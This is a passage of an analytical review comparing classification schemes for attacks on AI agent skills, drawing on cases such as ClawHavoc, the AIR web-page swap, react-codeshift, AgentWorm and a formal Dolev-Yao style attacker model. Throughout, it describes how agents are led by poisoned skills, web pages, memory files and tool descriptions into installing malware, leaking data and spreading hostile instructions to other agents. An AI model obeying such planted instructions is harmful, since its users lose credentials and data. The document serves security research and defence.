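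Behaviours B1 to B9 act on the machine. In order, they are data exfiltration, credential theft, remote code execution, malware delivery, persistence, reverse shell (a connection that gives the attacker a command line), ransomware, resource abuse such as cryptocurrency mining, and privilege escalation. Behaviours B10 to B15 act on the agent: role hijack, safety bypass, instruction override, system prompt leak, goal hijacking and content manipulation. Only prompt injection can produce these last six. With four insertion strategies for code, three for prompts and three for mixtures, the scheme has

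(9 × 4) + (15 × 3) + (9 × 3) = 108 cells.

Attacks on the machine and attacks on the agent can overlap, although they are numbered separately. One skill from ClawHub added a command to Claude Code's settings file, so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code. Guo and colleagues include it in their examples of attacks on the agent, but its obvious label is persistence (B5), which they group with attacks on the machine.

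*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies research rather than attacks. It codes 50 papers, most of them on agent security, along six dimensions: the kind of failure, the phase of software engineering, the trust boundary, the resource at risk, the place where a control operates, and the type of evidence. A *trust boundary* is an interface at which assumptions about another party may fail, such as the one between an agent and the web pages it reads. The paper identifies seven trust boundaries and nine kinds of failure, which can overlap in a single incident.

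The coding shows that research on the supply chain is thin. Only two of the papers deal with it, compared with seventeen on the boundary between outside content and the agent. The figures for lifecycle phases are less reliable. Chen and colleagues define six phases, from specification to operations, but then count papers under headings such as memory and input that are not among the six. They also say they counted primary phases, yet the counts add up to 92 for 50 papers.

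### One skill under six schemes

Suppose a skill with an original name offers to track cryptocurrency prices. Its SKILL.md lists a helper program as a prerequisite, and the helper steals passwords. An agent with shell access can install the helper, or the user can do so by hand. Guo and colleagues found such a false prerequisite in 607 of the 703 malicious skills they collected from ClawHub. Two accounts published 569 of the 703, so the figure mostly reflects a few large campaigns.

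| Scheme | What it mainly sorts | If the agent installs the helper | If the user installs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj | Entry points, techniques and results, by phase | Prompt injection, privilege escalation and data exfiltration, all at execute | At most data exfiltration |
| Li and colleagues | Techniques, by phase of origin | Remote code fetch (T4.3), credential harvesting (T5.1) | T5.1, loosely |
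| Badhe and Tiwari | Broken trust assumptions, by stage | Metadata deception | Outside the threat model |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Techniques, by step of the attack | Remote script execution | Remote script execution |
| Guo and colleagues | Behaviour, vector and insertion strategy | Malware delivery (B4), vector unclear | Malware delivery (B4), vector unclear |
| Chen and colleagues | Kinds of failure, trust boundaries and four other dimensions | Supply-chain compromise | Supply-chain compromise |

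None of SkillFortify's six classes covers deceiving the user. Prompt injection comes closest, but Bhardwaj defines it as manipulating the model, and the model plays no part when a user follows a skill's instructions by hand. Even when the agent follows them, the definition fits imperfectly, because it covers metadata, configuration templates and tool results but doesn't mention the body of SKILL.md.

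SkillFortify's scanner could still flag the skill, though under the odd label of privilege escalation. Its catalogue uses that category for commands that download a script and immediately run it, and for other ways of running hidden or newly generated code. The term usually means gaining rights that one's account lacks, which a password stealer doesn't need because the user's own account can already read the user's passwords. Bhardwaj's wider definition includes any access beyond what a skill declares, so the label is defensible when the agent runs the command but makes little sense when the user does, because the skill's declaration never governed the user. An investigator who read the label in its usual sense might look for a stolen administrator account and overlook the browser's saved passwords.

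Industry classifications can take a similar approach. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, has a catalogue for agent skills. According to Li and colleagues, the catalogue places the consent gap under identity and privilege abuse.

Li and colleagues have a separate category for code execution, but in their entry for fetching remote code they assume that the agent does the fetching. For ClawHavoc itself, they list typosquatting, inflated rankings and credential harvesting. This list covers how the skills attracted users and what the attackers took, but leaves out the false prerequisite that connected the two. Badhe and Tiwari likewise assume an adversary who wants to manipulate an agent. Their metadata deception, in which a harmless description accompanies malicious instructions, applies only when the agent follows those instructions.

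The label in MalSkillBench is also uncertain because its definitions allow a skill with a false prerequisite to count as prompt injection or not. Guo and colleagues use such a skill as their example of prompt injection, comparing it to a phishing email addressed to an agent. But they later report that prompt injection is nearly absent from the ClawHub skills, most of which have false prerequisites. Under their definitions, malicious instructions in SKILL.md are prompt injection, whereas malicious code in a code block of the same file is code injection. ClawHavoc skills used a link for Windows and a terminal command for Macs, so one skill could get a different label for each operating system. Guo and colleagues treat the false prerequisite as a delivery mechanism, separate from their three labels.

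Liu, Chen and colleagues' label applies to both versions of the case because it does not depend on who runs the code. This also makes it less useful to a defender, since a sandbox around the agent can confine a helper only if the agent installs it.

### Matching the scheme to the job

The lifecycle schemes are the most useful for designing a defence, since each stage is a place to put a check. Badhe and Tiwari pair each stage with an assumption and a type of defence. For the authoring stage, they suggest comparing a skill's description with its contents. Li and colleagues' ratings help set priorities because they separate problems that a marketplace or agent maker could fix now from those that depend on a new standard. Chen and colleagues' dimensions can show what existing defences neglect. Of the twelve systems they compared, eleven addressed the agent's use of tools and none protected its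 stored memory.

SkillFortify's pairs suit the narrower purpose of stating which attacks a particular checker is meant to cover. To do this, they would need at least a separate class for code execution, and pairs for start-up code and for tampering with stored data.

A benchmark needs a scheme like MalSkillBench's, in which independent labels form a grid and empty cells show which attacks a test has missed. The ClawHub skills alone would have made a poor test, since 609 of the 703 delivered malware. Guo and colleagues therefore generated another 3,214 skills to fill all 108 cells. A detector's average score over this artificially balanced grid gives a rare attack about as much weight as a common one, so it does not predict how the detector would perform on a marketplace.

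The kill chain works best for describing an incident because it preserves the order of events on the machine. The description must still include how the skill reached the user, and Li and colleagues' T1 scenarios provide names for these routes. It should also include whether the agent or the user took the harmful step. None of the six schemes has a label for this, although it determines which defences could have worked.

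### Agreement between classifiers

A label is useful for comparing incidents only if different people would choose the same one. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured this. Two of the authors labelled each vulnerability independently, and the team calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.91 for the pattern labels, 0.89 for whether a skill was malicious and 0.83 for whether it had functions missing from its public description.

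These values are high, but the conditions favoured agreement. The two raters had devised the patterns themselves, so the test does not show whether an outsider could apply them. More than half of the vulnerabilities also came from the template campaign, whose near-identical skills are easy to label consistently. The figures for maliciousness do not quite match either. The paper reports 94.5% agreement after a review of 762 skills, which would mean about 42 disagreements, but it mentions only nine.

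Guo and colleagues had two reviewers label the ClawHub skills and settle differences by discussion. Both reviewers also checked 300 generated skills and agreed on every case, but these skills already had labels, and checking a label is easier than choosing one of 108 cells.

Bhardwaj, Li and colleagues, Badhe and Tiwari, and Chen and colleagues describe no comparable test when they present their schemes. One seems worthwhile, because Li and colleagues' classification of the Paperclip campaign omits remote code fetch, even though the altered skills told agents to fetch remote code. A second person using the same list might well have included it.

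## Classifying attacks by what a running agent takes in

A lifecycle scheme follows a skill's package, but a running agent also takes in material from outside the package, such as search results, emails and software it decides to install halfway through a task. *SOK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by these inputs. The title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of paper that organises earlier research. In its running example, an agent has to book a flight to a conference in Berlin and a nearby hotel. The agent searches the web for hotels and finds a blog claiming that one hotel gives a corporate discount through an outside service. It then downloads and runs a Python library that the blog suggests. Nobody could have vetted the blog or the library when setting up the agent, because nobody knew the agent would use them.

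Yang and colleagues use the term *stochastic dependency resolution* for the way an agent chooses some of its dependencies during a task, according to which text or tool seems relevant, and may choose differently next time. They contrast this with ordinary software, where a dependency such as numpy, a Python numerical library, resolves to one exact file before deployment. The contrast is too sharp, since that happens only if a developer has fixed numpy's version. Still, a package installer follows fixed rules that an analyst can work through beforehand, unlike a model's judgement of relevance.

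A check of the installed files therefore cannot cover everything the agent will depend on. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), a proposal for controls on running agents, lists things that can change between the check and a user's request. For example, a dependency of a dependency may update, or a model's address may start to lead to a different model. A check can list the outside sources that a skill names, but not what they will later contain or which others the agent will find.

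The attacker in this scheme, a "man in the environment", puts text or tools where an agent is likely to find them, without tampering with the model, its system prompt or the computers it runs on. Yang and colleagues divide what the agent finds into a *data supply chain*, the information that shapes its reasoning, and a *tool supply chain*, the programs and services through which it acts.

| Where it enters | Class | What enters | What the agent does with it | Harm |
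|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, one session | Indirect prompt injection | Instructions in a page, email or file | Follows them | Actions the user did not want |
| Data, one session | In-context learning attack | A long run of invented dialogues | Imitates the behaviour in them | Compliance with requests it would normally refuse |
| Data, later sessions | Knowledge base contamination | Hostile passages in a document store | Retrieves them as evidence | Wrong answers or actions on certain questions |
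| Data, later sessions | Long-term memory poisoning | Text that the agent saves | Reads it back as its own experience or orders | Altered behaviour until someone deletes the entry |
| Tool discovery | Hallucination squatting | A package under a name that models tend to invent | Installs it | The attacker's code runs |
| Tool discovery | Semantic masquerading | A description written to match common requests | Picks that tool over the right one | The user's data goes to the attacker's tool |
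| Tool implementation | Hidden backdoor | A working tool with a concealed function | Uses it normally | The concealed function runs too |
| Tool implementation | Transitive dependency exploitation | A malicious package that an honest tool needs | Installs it during set-up | Code runs before the tool does |
| Tool invocation | Over-privileged invocation | A request that the task does not justify | Carries it out with its own broad permissions | Leaks or damage through a legitimate tool |
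| Tool invocation | Argument injection | An altered address, file name or other value | Passes it to the right tool | The tool acts on the wrong target |

### Text that lasts for one session

In an experiment, Air Security (AIR) carried out an indirect prompt injection by changing a web page that its skill relied on, after the skill had passed review. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill contained instructions for agents to install a design tool by following documentation at an address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. The address led to the genuine documentation until AIR substituted a page with instructions to download and run a script.

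In the test, the script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which let the company count the agents it had reached. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* attributes the count of roughly 26,000 agents to AIR. Li and colleagues write that AIR "obtained control" of the agents, but the test did not go that far. A real attacker's options would have depended on each agent's permissions.

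Yang and colleagues call such attacks transient because they typically end when the session is reset. The damage can outlast the text, however, because a reset does not revoke a stolen key or remove any program that a script left behind.

The other one-session class relies on *in-context learning*, a model's tendency to continue patterns in its input. The attacker supplies hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant helps with harmful requests, and the model becomes more likely to help too. As evidence, Yang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 research on "many-shot jailbreaking", in which the attacker writes the prompt directly. That research shows that the technique works on a model, but not that agents pick up such text from their surroundings. They cite no case from 2025 or 2026.

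### Text that the agent stores

Many agents search a store of documents and add the closest matches to the model's input. An attacker who can add a document to the store must write one that matches the victim's question closely enough for the search to return it and then steers the model's answer. Yang and colleagues report success rates above 80% for AgentPoison, a 2024 attack whose planted passages stay unused until a question contains a chosen trigger. They also cite the newer *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang and colleagues, 2025), which attacks stores that record links between facts. The attacker alters the links so that the retrieved text passes a statistical filter but misleads the agent.

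Long-term memory differs from other inputs because the agent writes it. The MINJA attack plants false records there using only queries, with an average success rate of 76.8% according to Yang and colleagues. It works only if the attacker's queries are stored in the same memory as the victim's, so an agent with a single user is less exposed.

*AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates an attack on an agent's standing instructions. Another agent sends the victim a message that presents an edit to AGENTS.md, a file of such instructions, as a legitimate configuration update, and the victim makes the edit. The software loads this file into the system prompt at the start of every session, and the model then treats the new entry as authoritative. The entry remains after the message is deleted, or after the skill is removed if a skill made the edit. Li and colleagues repeat Snyk's advice that users inspect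 these files after installing skills from untrusted sources.

### Finding, loading and using a tool

Yang and colleagues describe the use of a tool as three steps:

resolve(intent) → tool identifier

load(tool identifier) → running code

invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

In the last step, T is the tool, θ the arguments the agent passes to it, and C the context in which it runs, including any credentials. The tool returns an output o to the model and makes a change Δ in the outside world. An attack can corrupt one step while the other two work normally.

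The best-documented discovery case began by mistake in October 2025, when someone added 47 skills written by a language model to a public repository, according to Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. At least two included instructions to run `react-codeshift`, a package that did not exist and whose name blends those of two real tools. By January 2026 the name appeared in 237 repositories. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered it himself with an empty package before an attacker could. The package was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, which is normal for automated scanners, and 12 more times over the next five days.

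Eriksen attributes the 12 downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but the download count does not show whether an agent ran the command or a person pasted it. The case also fits its class imperfectly, because Yang and colleagues describe agents inventing a name while they plan. Here the name was written in the skill files, so a checker could have looked it up and found no such package. Li and colleagues point out that such a check does not stop an attacker from claiming the name afterwards.

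Semantic masquerading uses a tool's description to change which tool the agent chooses. Yang and colleagues cite *MPMA* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), an attack that manipulates which MCP tools a model prefers. Badhe and Tiwari include several variants in a test framework built on 327 real skills. In one, the attacker publishes many near-copies of a malicious skill so that a search is more likely to return one of them. In another, the attacker puts phrases in the description that match a particular kind of request.

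*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* adds that someone can change an agent's behaviour by editing a tool description, without touching the code or the version number, and claims that no conventional supply-chain tool checks these descriptions. This is too pessimistic for skills, because the description is part of SKILL.md and comparing the file with an earlier copy would reveal the edit. The claim fits remote MCP servers better, since they can send the agent a new description without changing anything on the user's machine.

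In attacks at the implementation step, the agent picks the tool it meant to pick, but the tool contains harmful code. Koi found two real examples on ClawHub, both backdoored market-search skills. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes Bad-Skill, a variant that is harder to spot because the skill comes with a machine-learning model trained to misbehave. A reviewer would find no suspicious line of code, because the behaviour is in the model's learned parameters. The attack succeeded in 97.5% to 99.5% of attempts and largely preserved the bundled model's normal accuracy. Yang and colleagues' evidence for this class is a 2024 study of backdoored agent models, which is an odd fit because their scheme assumes the attacker does not alter the agent's model.

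Harmful code can also arrive through a package that a harmless-looking tool needs. In January 2026 the security company SafeDep showed this with a Python script that lists its packages without version numbers. Each time the agent runs the script, the installer can fetch the current versions without notifying the user. An attacker who later publishes a malicious version reaches every copy of the skill without changing any of its files. Li and colleagues call the attack undetectable at review because no malicious package exists yet. However, reviewers can see that the version numbers are missing, and SkillScan already flagged such lines as the most common weakness it found.

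Invocation attacks can succeed even when the agent uses the right tool and the code is sound. In over-privileged invocation, the agent becomes a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. In February 2026, Mitiga Labs published a skill on skills.sh that posed as a testing utility. Li and colleagues report that, once active, the skill sent a developer's whole codebase to an outside server in four interactions and left the audit log empty. It used file and network access that the agent already had. The weakness is common in programming agents. Chen and colleagues report that audits between April and September 2025 found exploitable flaws in at least eight products, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

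Liu, Chen and colleagues found an email skill with an instruction to blind-copy certain messages to an attacker, a clear case of argument injection. The mail program and the user's account were both legitimate, and only the blind-copy address was wrong. A rule that only allows or forbids sending email would miss this attack, but a rule about permitted recipients could catch it.

### The viral agent loop

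Another agent may later read the change Δ that one agent makes. Yang and colleagues define a *viral agent loop* by three conditions: agent A takes in a harmful text P, A's action writes Δ, which contains P, somewhere outside A, and agent B later retrieves Δ. An agent that edits a shared wiki or answers email could pass on a hostile instruction this way. The loop can occur without any flaw in the code if the agents follow instructions and have permission to write.

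The definition covers a single step from A to B. For the text to keep spreading, each affected agent must on average affect at least one more. If an agent's post reaches ten others and one in twenty follows it, each affected agent affects an average of 0.5 others, and the spread dies out. The danger therefore depends on how many agents share a channel and how often they obey what they read there.

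Researchers have built several such loops. Morris II used an email agent that leaked information from its context and forwarded the hostile text through its own mail tool. In the *AgentWorm* demonstration, the entry in AGENTS.md also makes the victim add the worm's text to its messages in shared channels. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports attacks that spread between different agent products without human action, again through files that the software loads automatically. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of worm, which uses a language model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Its makers released it only inside an isolated virtual network.

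Yang and colleagues conclude that patching is insufficient against the viral loop, which is true if patching means repairing coding errors. But the loop in *AgentWorm* also depends on a design decision to let the agent rewrite its own standing instructions and to load them without checks. A manufacturer could require the user's approval for such edits. Li and colleagues likewise list the poisoning of memory files among the problems that can be addressed without changing the skills standard.

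There is little evidence of one agent infecting another outside demonstrations. Li and colleagues examined seven incidents involving skills and found no documented case. The spread of `react-codeshift` comes closest, because text written by one model ended up as instructions for other agents in hundreds of places. Eriksen describes it as "agents teaching agents", but people seem to have done much of the copying. About 100 of the repositories were direct copies of the original, and one user had put the skill into more than 30 of their own. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that prompt infection, the spread of instructions from agent to agent, is among the attacks that existing defences cover least.

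### A clean skill and a hostile web page

Suppose an honest author publishes a skill that summarises any web page the user names. The skill's files are harmless and never change. A user asks for a summary of a supplier's price list, but a stranger has hidden instructions in the page. The instructions tell the agent to send a password file to an outside address and to save a note in AGENTS.md about returning to the page every day.

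In the runtime scheme, the page counts as indirect prompt injection, the agent's use of the password file as over-privileged invocation, and the saved note as long-term memory poisoning.

A lifecycle scheme tracks the skill package, but in this attack nothing goes wrong with the package at any stage. Badhe and Tiwari assume an attacker who exploits the skill ecosystem, for example by publishing or altering a skill, and the stranger who wrote the web page did neither. Bhardwaj comes closer to covering the attack, because SkillFortify's definition of prompt injection includes the values that tools return, and a fetched page could count as one. But none of Bhardwaj's four kinds of attacker is the author of a web page, and the formal model treats every message from an attacker as a skill package.

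Li and colleagues' lifecycle scheme does include this case under indirect injection, where they note that the skill itself may be legitimate. The entry is an exception to the scheme's logic, though, because the attack originates during execution and the skill is not its source. Blocking the skill or returning to an older version would achieve little, because another skill or the agent's own web tool could fetch the same page. In their entry for memory poisoning, Li and colleagues also assume that the skill writes the hostile text, whereas here the page caused the agent to write it.

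A scanner could still warn the user. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* has a medium-severity category for skills that fetch untrusted outside content, which would include this skill and every other one that reads the web. The warning indicates that the skill is exposed to such content and is not evidence that its author is dishonest.

That exposure is common. Li and colleagues report that AIR's researchers scanned 142,836 skills and found that 17,822 (12.5%) refer to outside sources of instructions that the researchers considered untrustworthy. The security company PromptArmor counted references to any outside address and found them in 522,456 of 1,046,413 skills, or about half. Both companies have an interest in reporting large numbers, and neither figure measures attacks. Both counts might miss a skill that fetches whatever address the user supplies, because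 its files need not contain an address.

In the confirmed thefts on ClawHub and skills.sh, the attacker had written or altered the skill itself. The evidence for attacks using hostile text from outside the skill comes mostly from researchers. Grith, a security vendor, summarises one such report, Orca Security's RoguePilot, in which instructions sat in a comment thread on a code repository until an agent processed the thread during normal work. This closely resembles the price-list case, except that the instructions were in a comment thread instead of a web page.

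### A skill is both text and tool

Yang and colleagues write about tools in general, and a skill does not fit neatly into either of their branches. Its description is text that influences discovery, its body is text the agent follows, and its scripts are code the agent loads and runs. The body is also hard to place within the data branch. It leaves the model's context when the session ends but returns in every later session where the agent selects the skill, without anyone tampering with the agent's memory.

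Attackers can combine a skill's text and code. *SkillJect* (2026) presents a program that rewrites SKILL.md so that a helper script appears to be a compulsory first step. The script contains the harmful code, and the text leads the agent to run it. In the runtime scheme, this is both prompt injection and a malicious implementation, whereas Guo and colleagues' MalSkillBench has a single label for such mixtures. The instruction may look like ordinary set-up to a defender who checks only the text, and the script alone does not show that the agent will run it every time.

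Tests also suggest that skills are an unusually effective way to deliver hostile text. *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports that in ClawSafety, a benchmark of OpenClaw agents, malicious skill files had the highest attack success rate of any injection route, averaging 69.4% across models. This is probably because agents load skills in order to follow the instructions in them.

The branches overlap for ordinary tools as well. A tool's output o returns to the model as text, so every invocation adds to the data supply chain, and Δ may be a file that the agent reads the next day. An incident can cross between the branches several times, and an investigator may learn little from the last harmful action about where the incident began. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* gives three possible explanations for such an action: the model chose badly, someone manipulated a tool description,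 or someone compromised a dependency. To tell them apart, the investigator needs a record of where each text and tool came from and which version the agent used.

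## A formal model of the attacker

Researchers can get a result that does not depend on a list of known attacks by defining an attacker's powers and asking what any combination of them could achieve. The best-known definition comes from a 1983 paper on encrypted messages. Bhardwaj adapts it to skills and uses it as the standard attacker for SkillFortify.

### Breaking a protocol without breaking the encryption

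Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, study networks in which each user X has an encryption function E_X that everyone can use and a decryption function D_X that only X knows. A message has three fields: the sender's name, the encrypted text and the receiver's name. Suppose Alice (A) wants to send Bob (B) a secret M, and the protocol has Bob return the secret to confirm that it arrived:

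1. Alice sends (A, E_B(M), B).
2. Bob replies (B, E_A(M), A).

Zoe (Z), another user of the network, intercepts Alice's message. She cannot read E_B(M), but she can put her own name in the sender field and send Bob (Z, E_B(M), B). Bob follows the protocol, decrypts the text and replies with (B, E_Z(M), Z). Zoe decrypts his reply with her own function to recover M.

The repair is to put the sender's name inside the encrypted text, so that Alice sends E_B(MA). Dolev and Yao prove that this version is secure in their model. They also show that an extra layer of encryption, which looks like an improvement, makes the protocol breakable again, the kind of flaw that informal security arguments easily miss.

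The Dolev-Yao model assumes that nobody can break the encryption or tamper with the public directory of encryption functions. The attacker can obtain every message on the network, start a conversation with any user and receive messages from any user. In *Dolev-Yao is no better than Machiavelli*, Syverson, Meadows and Cervesato (2000) write these powers as ten explicit rules, including rules for intercepting and injecting messages, splitting and joining them, and encrypting or decrypting with a known key. The model is still in use. *Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (2026) keeps the attacker's control of the network and the unbreakable encryption, but also gives the attacker information that leaks through side channels, such as a device's timing.

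### Skill packages as messages

In Bhardwaj's version, called DY-Skill, the supply chain replaces the network and skill packages replace the messages. A skill message has four parts:

m = (name, ver, payload, caps)

The payload is the skill's code and configuration, and caps is the set of capabilities the skill declares. The message for the spreadsheet summariser could be (`sheet-summary`, 1.0, its files, {(filesystem, READ), (shell, WRITE)}), with these two capabilities because the skill reads a file and runs a command.

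The attacker has a knowledge set K of skill messages, which can grow but never shrink, and six operations:

| Operation | What the attacker does | Added to K |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Copies a package in transit | The package |
| Inject | Adds a package to a registry | The package |
| Modify | Replaces a package in transit | Both packages |
| Drop | Stops a package in transit | The package |
| Forge a skill | Creates a package with any content, including a copied name or false declarations | The new package |
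| Compromise a registry | Replaces a package that a registry already holds | Not specified |

Bhardwaj adapts the first four from the classical attacker and adds the last two for skills. The paper's introduction has a different list: intercept, inject, synthesise, decompose and replay. Replay doesn't need its own entry in the table, since an attacker can intercept a package and inject it later. But the table also omits synthesise and decompose, which leaves a gap. The attacker may inject only packages "constructible" from K, and Bhardwaj, unlike the classical model, gives no rules for constructing one.

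The gap does little harm, since forging already lets the attacker create almost any package. But it shows that the attacker's knowledge matters less here than in the original model, where Zoe could not make up Alice's secret and had to trick Bob into revealing it. Someone attacking a skill registry can write a malicious skill from scratch, and the main thing they cannot forge is another person's signature.

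### A package replaced after publication

Suppose an author publishes `sheet-summary` as the message m, with payload p, in registry r. An attacker who controls the registry could replace it in three steps:

1. **Intercept.** The attacker copies m, so K₁ = K₀ ∪ {m}.
2. **Forge a skill.** The attacker creates s′ = (`sheet-summary`, 1.0, p′, caps), where p′ is p with an added line that uploads the user's spreadsheet. Now K₂ = K₁ ∪ {s′}.
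3. **Compromise the registry.** The attacker swaps the packages, so r′ = (r \ {m}) ∪ {s′}.

Anyone who now installs `sheet-summary` gets s′, which has the same name, version and declared capabilities as the original. The attacker could also have used *modify* to replace m in transit, but that would have affected only one download.

Writing the attack out this way helps a defender see where a check would work. A review at publication would have covered only m and missed s′. A scan on the user's machine would cover the altered copy and might detect that it uses the network without declaring it. Comparing the download with a hash of m would also reveal the swap, as long as the hash did not come from the compromised registry.

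Signatures could also stop the attack, because a DY-Skill attacker cannot forge one without the signing key. If the author had signed m and the user's software required that author's signature, the software would reject s′. However, Bhardwaj reports that OpenClaw's marketplace does not require signatures, and leaves signing in SkillFortify to a later version.

The definition attaches this limit only to the sixth operation, and a skill message has no field for a signature. Presumably the limit applies to every operation, since otherwise an attacker could forge a signed skill and inject it without using the sixth.

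### The maximality theorem

Bhardwaj's first theorem is that the DY-Skill attacker is as powerful as any *symbolic attacker* on the supply chain. A symbolic attacker handles messages as whole objects with known parts and cannot, for example, guess a key or exploit a weakness in the encryption. Bhardwaj claims that for every such attacker 𝒜′, some DY-Skill attacker has a sequence of actions that reproduces every observable effect of 𝒜′.

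The proof works by simulation, which means that the DY-Skill attacker copies 𝒜′ one action at a time. Let K(t) be what the DY-Skill attacker knows after t actions and K′(t) what 𝒜′ knows. Both begin with the publicly available skills, so K(0) ⊇ K′(0). Now suppose that K(t) ⊇ K′(t) and that 𝒜′ acts again. There are six cases:

- If 𝒜′ reads a package, the DY-Skill attacker intercepts it.
- If 𝒜′ puts a package into a registry, the DY-Skill attacker injects it.
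- If 𝒜′ replaces a package in transit, the DY-Skill attacker uses *modify*.
- If 𝒜′ suppresses a package, the DY-Skill attacker drops it.
- If 𝒜′ writes a malicious skill, the DY-Skill attacker forges the same skill.
- If 𝒜′ changes a registry entry, the DY-Skill attacker compromises the registry in the same way.

In each case the DY-Skill attacker causes the same effect and learns at least as much as 𝒜′, so K(t + 1) ⊇ K′(t + 1). The same argument applies to every later action. Bhardwaj concludes that any defence secure against the DY-Skill attacker is secure against all symbolic attackers, so designers need to consider only that attacker.

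### Whether the list of operations is complete

The proof's six cases restate the attacker's six operations, so the proof works only if a symbolic attacker can do nothing else. Bhardwaj does not define symbolic attackers separately, so there is no definition to check the list against. In the full proof in the appendix, Bhardwaj asserts that any action "falls into exactly one of the following categories" but gives no argument for it. The proof therefore establishes only that an attacker with these six operations can imitate any attacker limited to the same six, which is true almost by definition.

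The six operations do not cover some known attacks. The AIR experiment changed a web page that a skill told agents to read, and none of the operations changes a web page. The proof also does not fully cover insiders, one of Bhardwaj's four kinds of attacker. An insider may have a signing key or know a company's private skills, but the proof starts both attackers with public skills only. Giving both more initial knowledge would fix this, but covering the web page attack would require a new operation.

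The appendix also describes a different attacker. The main text's attacker interferes with packages on their way from author to user, whereas the appendix's attacker controls the channel between the agent's software and the environment where the skill runs, and could alter the row count that `summarise.py` returns. It can also be any efficient randomised program, which is a broader class than symbolic attackers. The two theorems are different, although the appendix presents the second as a restatement of the first. The same style of argument works in both settings.

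Bhardwaj models the proof on an earlier maximality result by Iliano Cervesato and cites it as a 2001 workshop paper. The record for Lindell and Cervesato's *The Dolev-Yaho [sic] Intruder is the Most Powerful Attacker* (2001) lists it as a short presentation without an abstract at the LICS conference. Cervesato's slides from October 2001, *Expressing Type-Flaw Attacks in a Strongly Typed Language*, describe the framework behind the result, MSR, a language for writing protocols as rules.

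In MSR, an attacker can be any set of rules that passes two checks. Each rule must use data of the right type, so that a name does not appear where a key belongs, and no participant may use someone else's private data, such as a signing key. These checks define the possible attackers without reference to the Dolev–Yao operations, so proving that the Dolev–Yao attacker can match them all is not trivial. DY-Skill borrows the form of Cervesato's proof but has no language like MSR for skills.

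Even Cervesato's result holds only for attacks that MSR can express. The same slides include an attack in which a participant mistakes a name for a random number. Cervesato explains that MSR's type rules made this mistake impossible to express, and proposes loosening them.

Syverson and colleagues also study "Machiavellian" attackers, which are more restricted than the Dolev–Yao attacker: they refuse to share long-term keys and send only messages in the protocol's proper format. Against common authentication protocols, they can still mount every attack available to the Dolev–Yao attacker, because honest users would discard a badly formed message. The proof depends on assumptions about what honest users can recognise, which the paper states and partly questions.

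An incomplete list of the attacker's powers has misled researchers before. *From Absence of Certain Vulnerabilities towards Security Proofs* (Backes and Schunter, 2006) describes a protocol for a shopping program that visits several shops and collects signed offers. Each shop's signature also covers a hash of the previous offer, so that no shop can change earlier offers unnoticed. A researcher proved this property in a Dolev–Yao model with the theorem prover Isabelle. Others then found a simple attack that always works, in which a dishonest shop sends out its own shopping program, gets earlier shops to sign new offers and puts these into the original chain. The model did not include this move, although the attacker in Dolev and Yao's 1983 model could already start conversations with other users.

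Backes and Schunter conclude that Dolev–Yao models are good at finding flaws and at showing resistance to known strategies, but do not prove that no attack exists. They propose a shared catalogue of attackers' powers that grows as people discover new ones. DY-Skill is more convincing as a first version of such a catalogue than as a description of the strongest possible attacker. Adding an operation that changes outside content would be enough to cover the AIR experiment.

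### The perfect sandbox assumption

Bhardwaj assumes a perfect sandbox, much as Dolev and Yao assume perfect encryption. A skill in such a sandbox cannot access a resource unless it has a capability for that resource. Under this assumption, the altered `sheet-summary` could not upload anything, because it declares no network capability.

The formal statement compares resources but not access levels, so taken literally, it would let a skill with permission to read files also write to them. Bhardwaj's later rule for checking actions at runtime fixes this by comparing levels too. But both versions treat the file system as a single resource, so even a sandbox that enforced them perfectly would let a skill with permission to read a spreadsheet read the user's SSH keys.

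Neither version of the maximality proof uses the assumption. It matters afterwards, when a defender wants to treat a skill's declared capabilities as a limit on what the skill can do. For that purpose, it is riskier than assuming perfect encryption, because a protocol designer can usually choose encryption that has survived years of expert attack, whereas many users run skills with no sandbox at all. Bhardwaj promises to relax the assumption when discussing real sandboxes, but the sandboxing section specifies what a correct sandbox would guarantee and leaves building one to future work.

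An attacker could get around such protection through a flaw that OpenClaw fixed on 30 January 2026. OpenClaw's control page accepted a server address from a link and sent the user's login token there without asking. According to Bhardwaj, one click on a malicious link let an attacker obtain the token and run commands through the victim's gateway, which can also change the agent's tool policy. The attacker did not need a skill, so DY-Skill has no operation for this attack. Bhardwaj agrees that it was not a supply chain attack, but cites it as evidence that the software that runs skills is worth attacking.

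### What the agent does with the package

Zoe's attack is predictable because the protocol makes Bob decrypt any text that arrives and return it to the named sender. DY-Skill has no corresponding rule for an agent. It represents the payload as a string of bits and does not connect the sentences in that string to the actions a language model will take after reading them.

This omission does not affect the maximality proof, because two attackers who deliver the same package to the same agent create the same risk, however the agent interprets it. It does matter for showing that a delivered package is harmless, because that depends on what the agent, or a user following the skill's instructions by hand, does next. SkillFortify's permission check therefore has to be based on the package's contents, and its soundness theorem does not rely on the maximality theorem.

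## Checking a skill's permissions before installation

A check before installation can compare what a skill's files appear to do with what the author says the skill needs. SkillFortify first infers capabilities from the skill's contents, then searches the contents for known threat patterns, and finally tests whether the inferred capabilities exceed the declared ones. Bhardwaj proves that the comparison is sound, but the value of that proof depends on how finely the model describes permissions and how much of a skill the parser can read.

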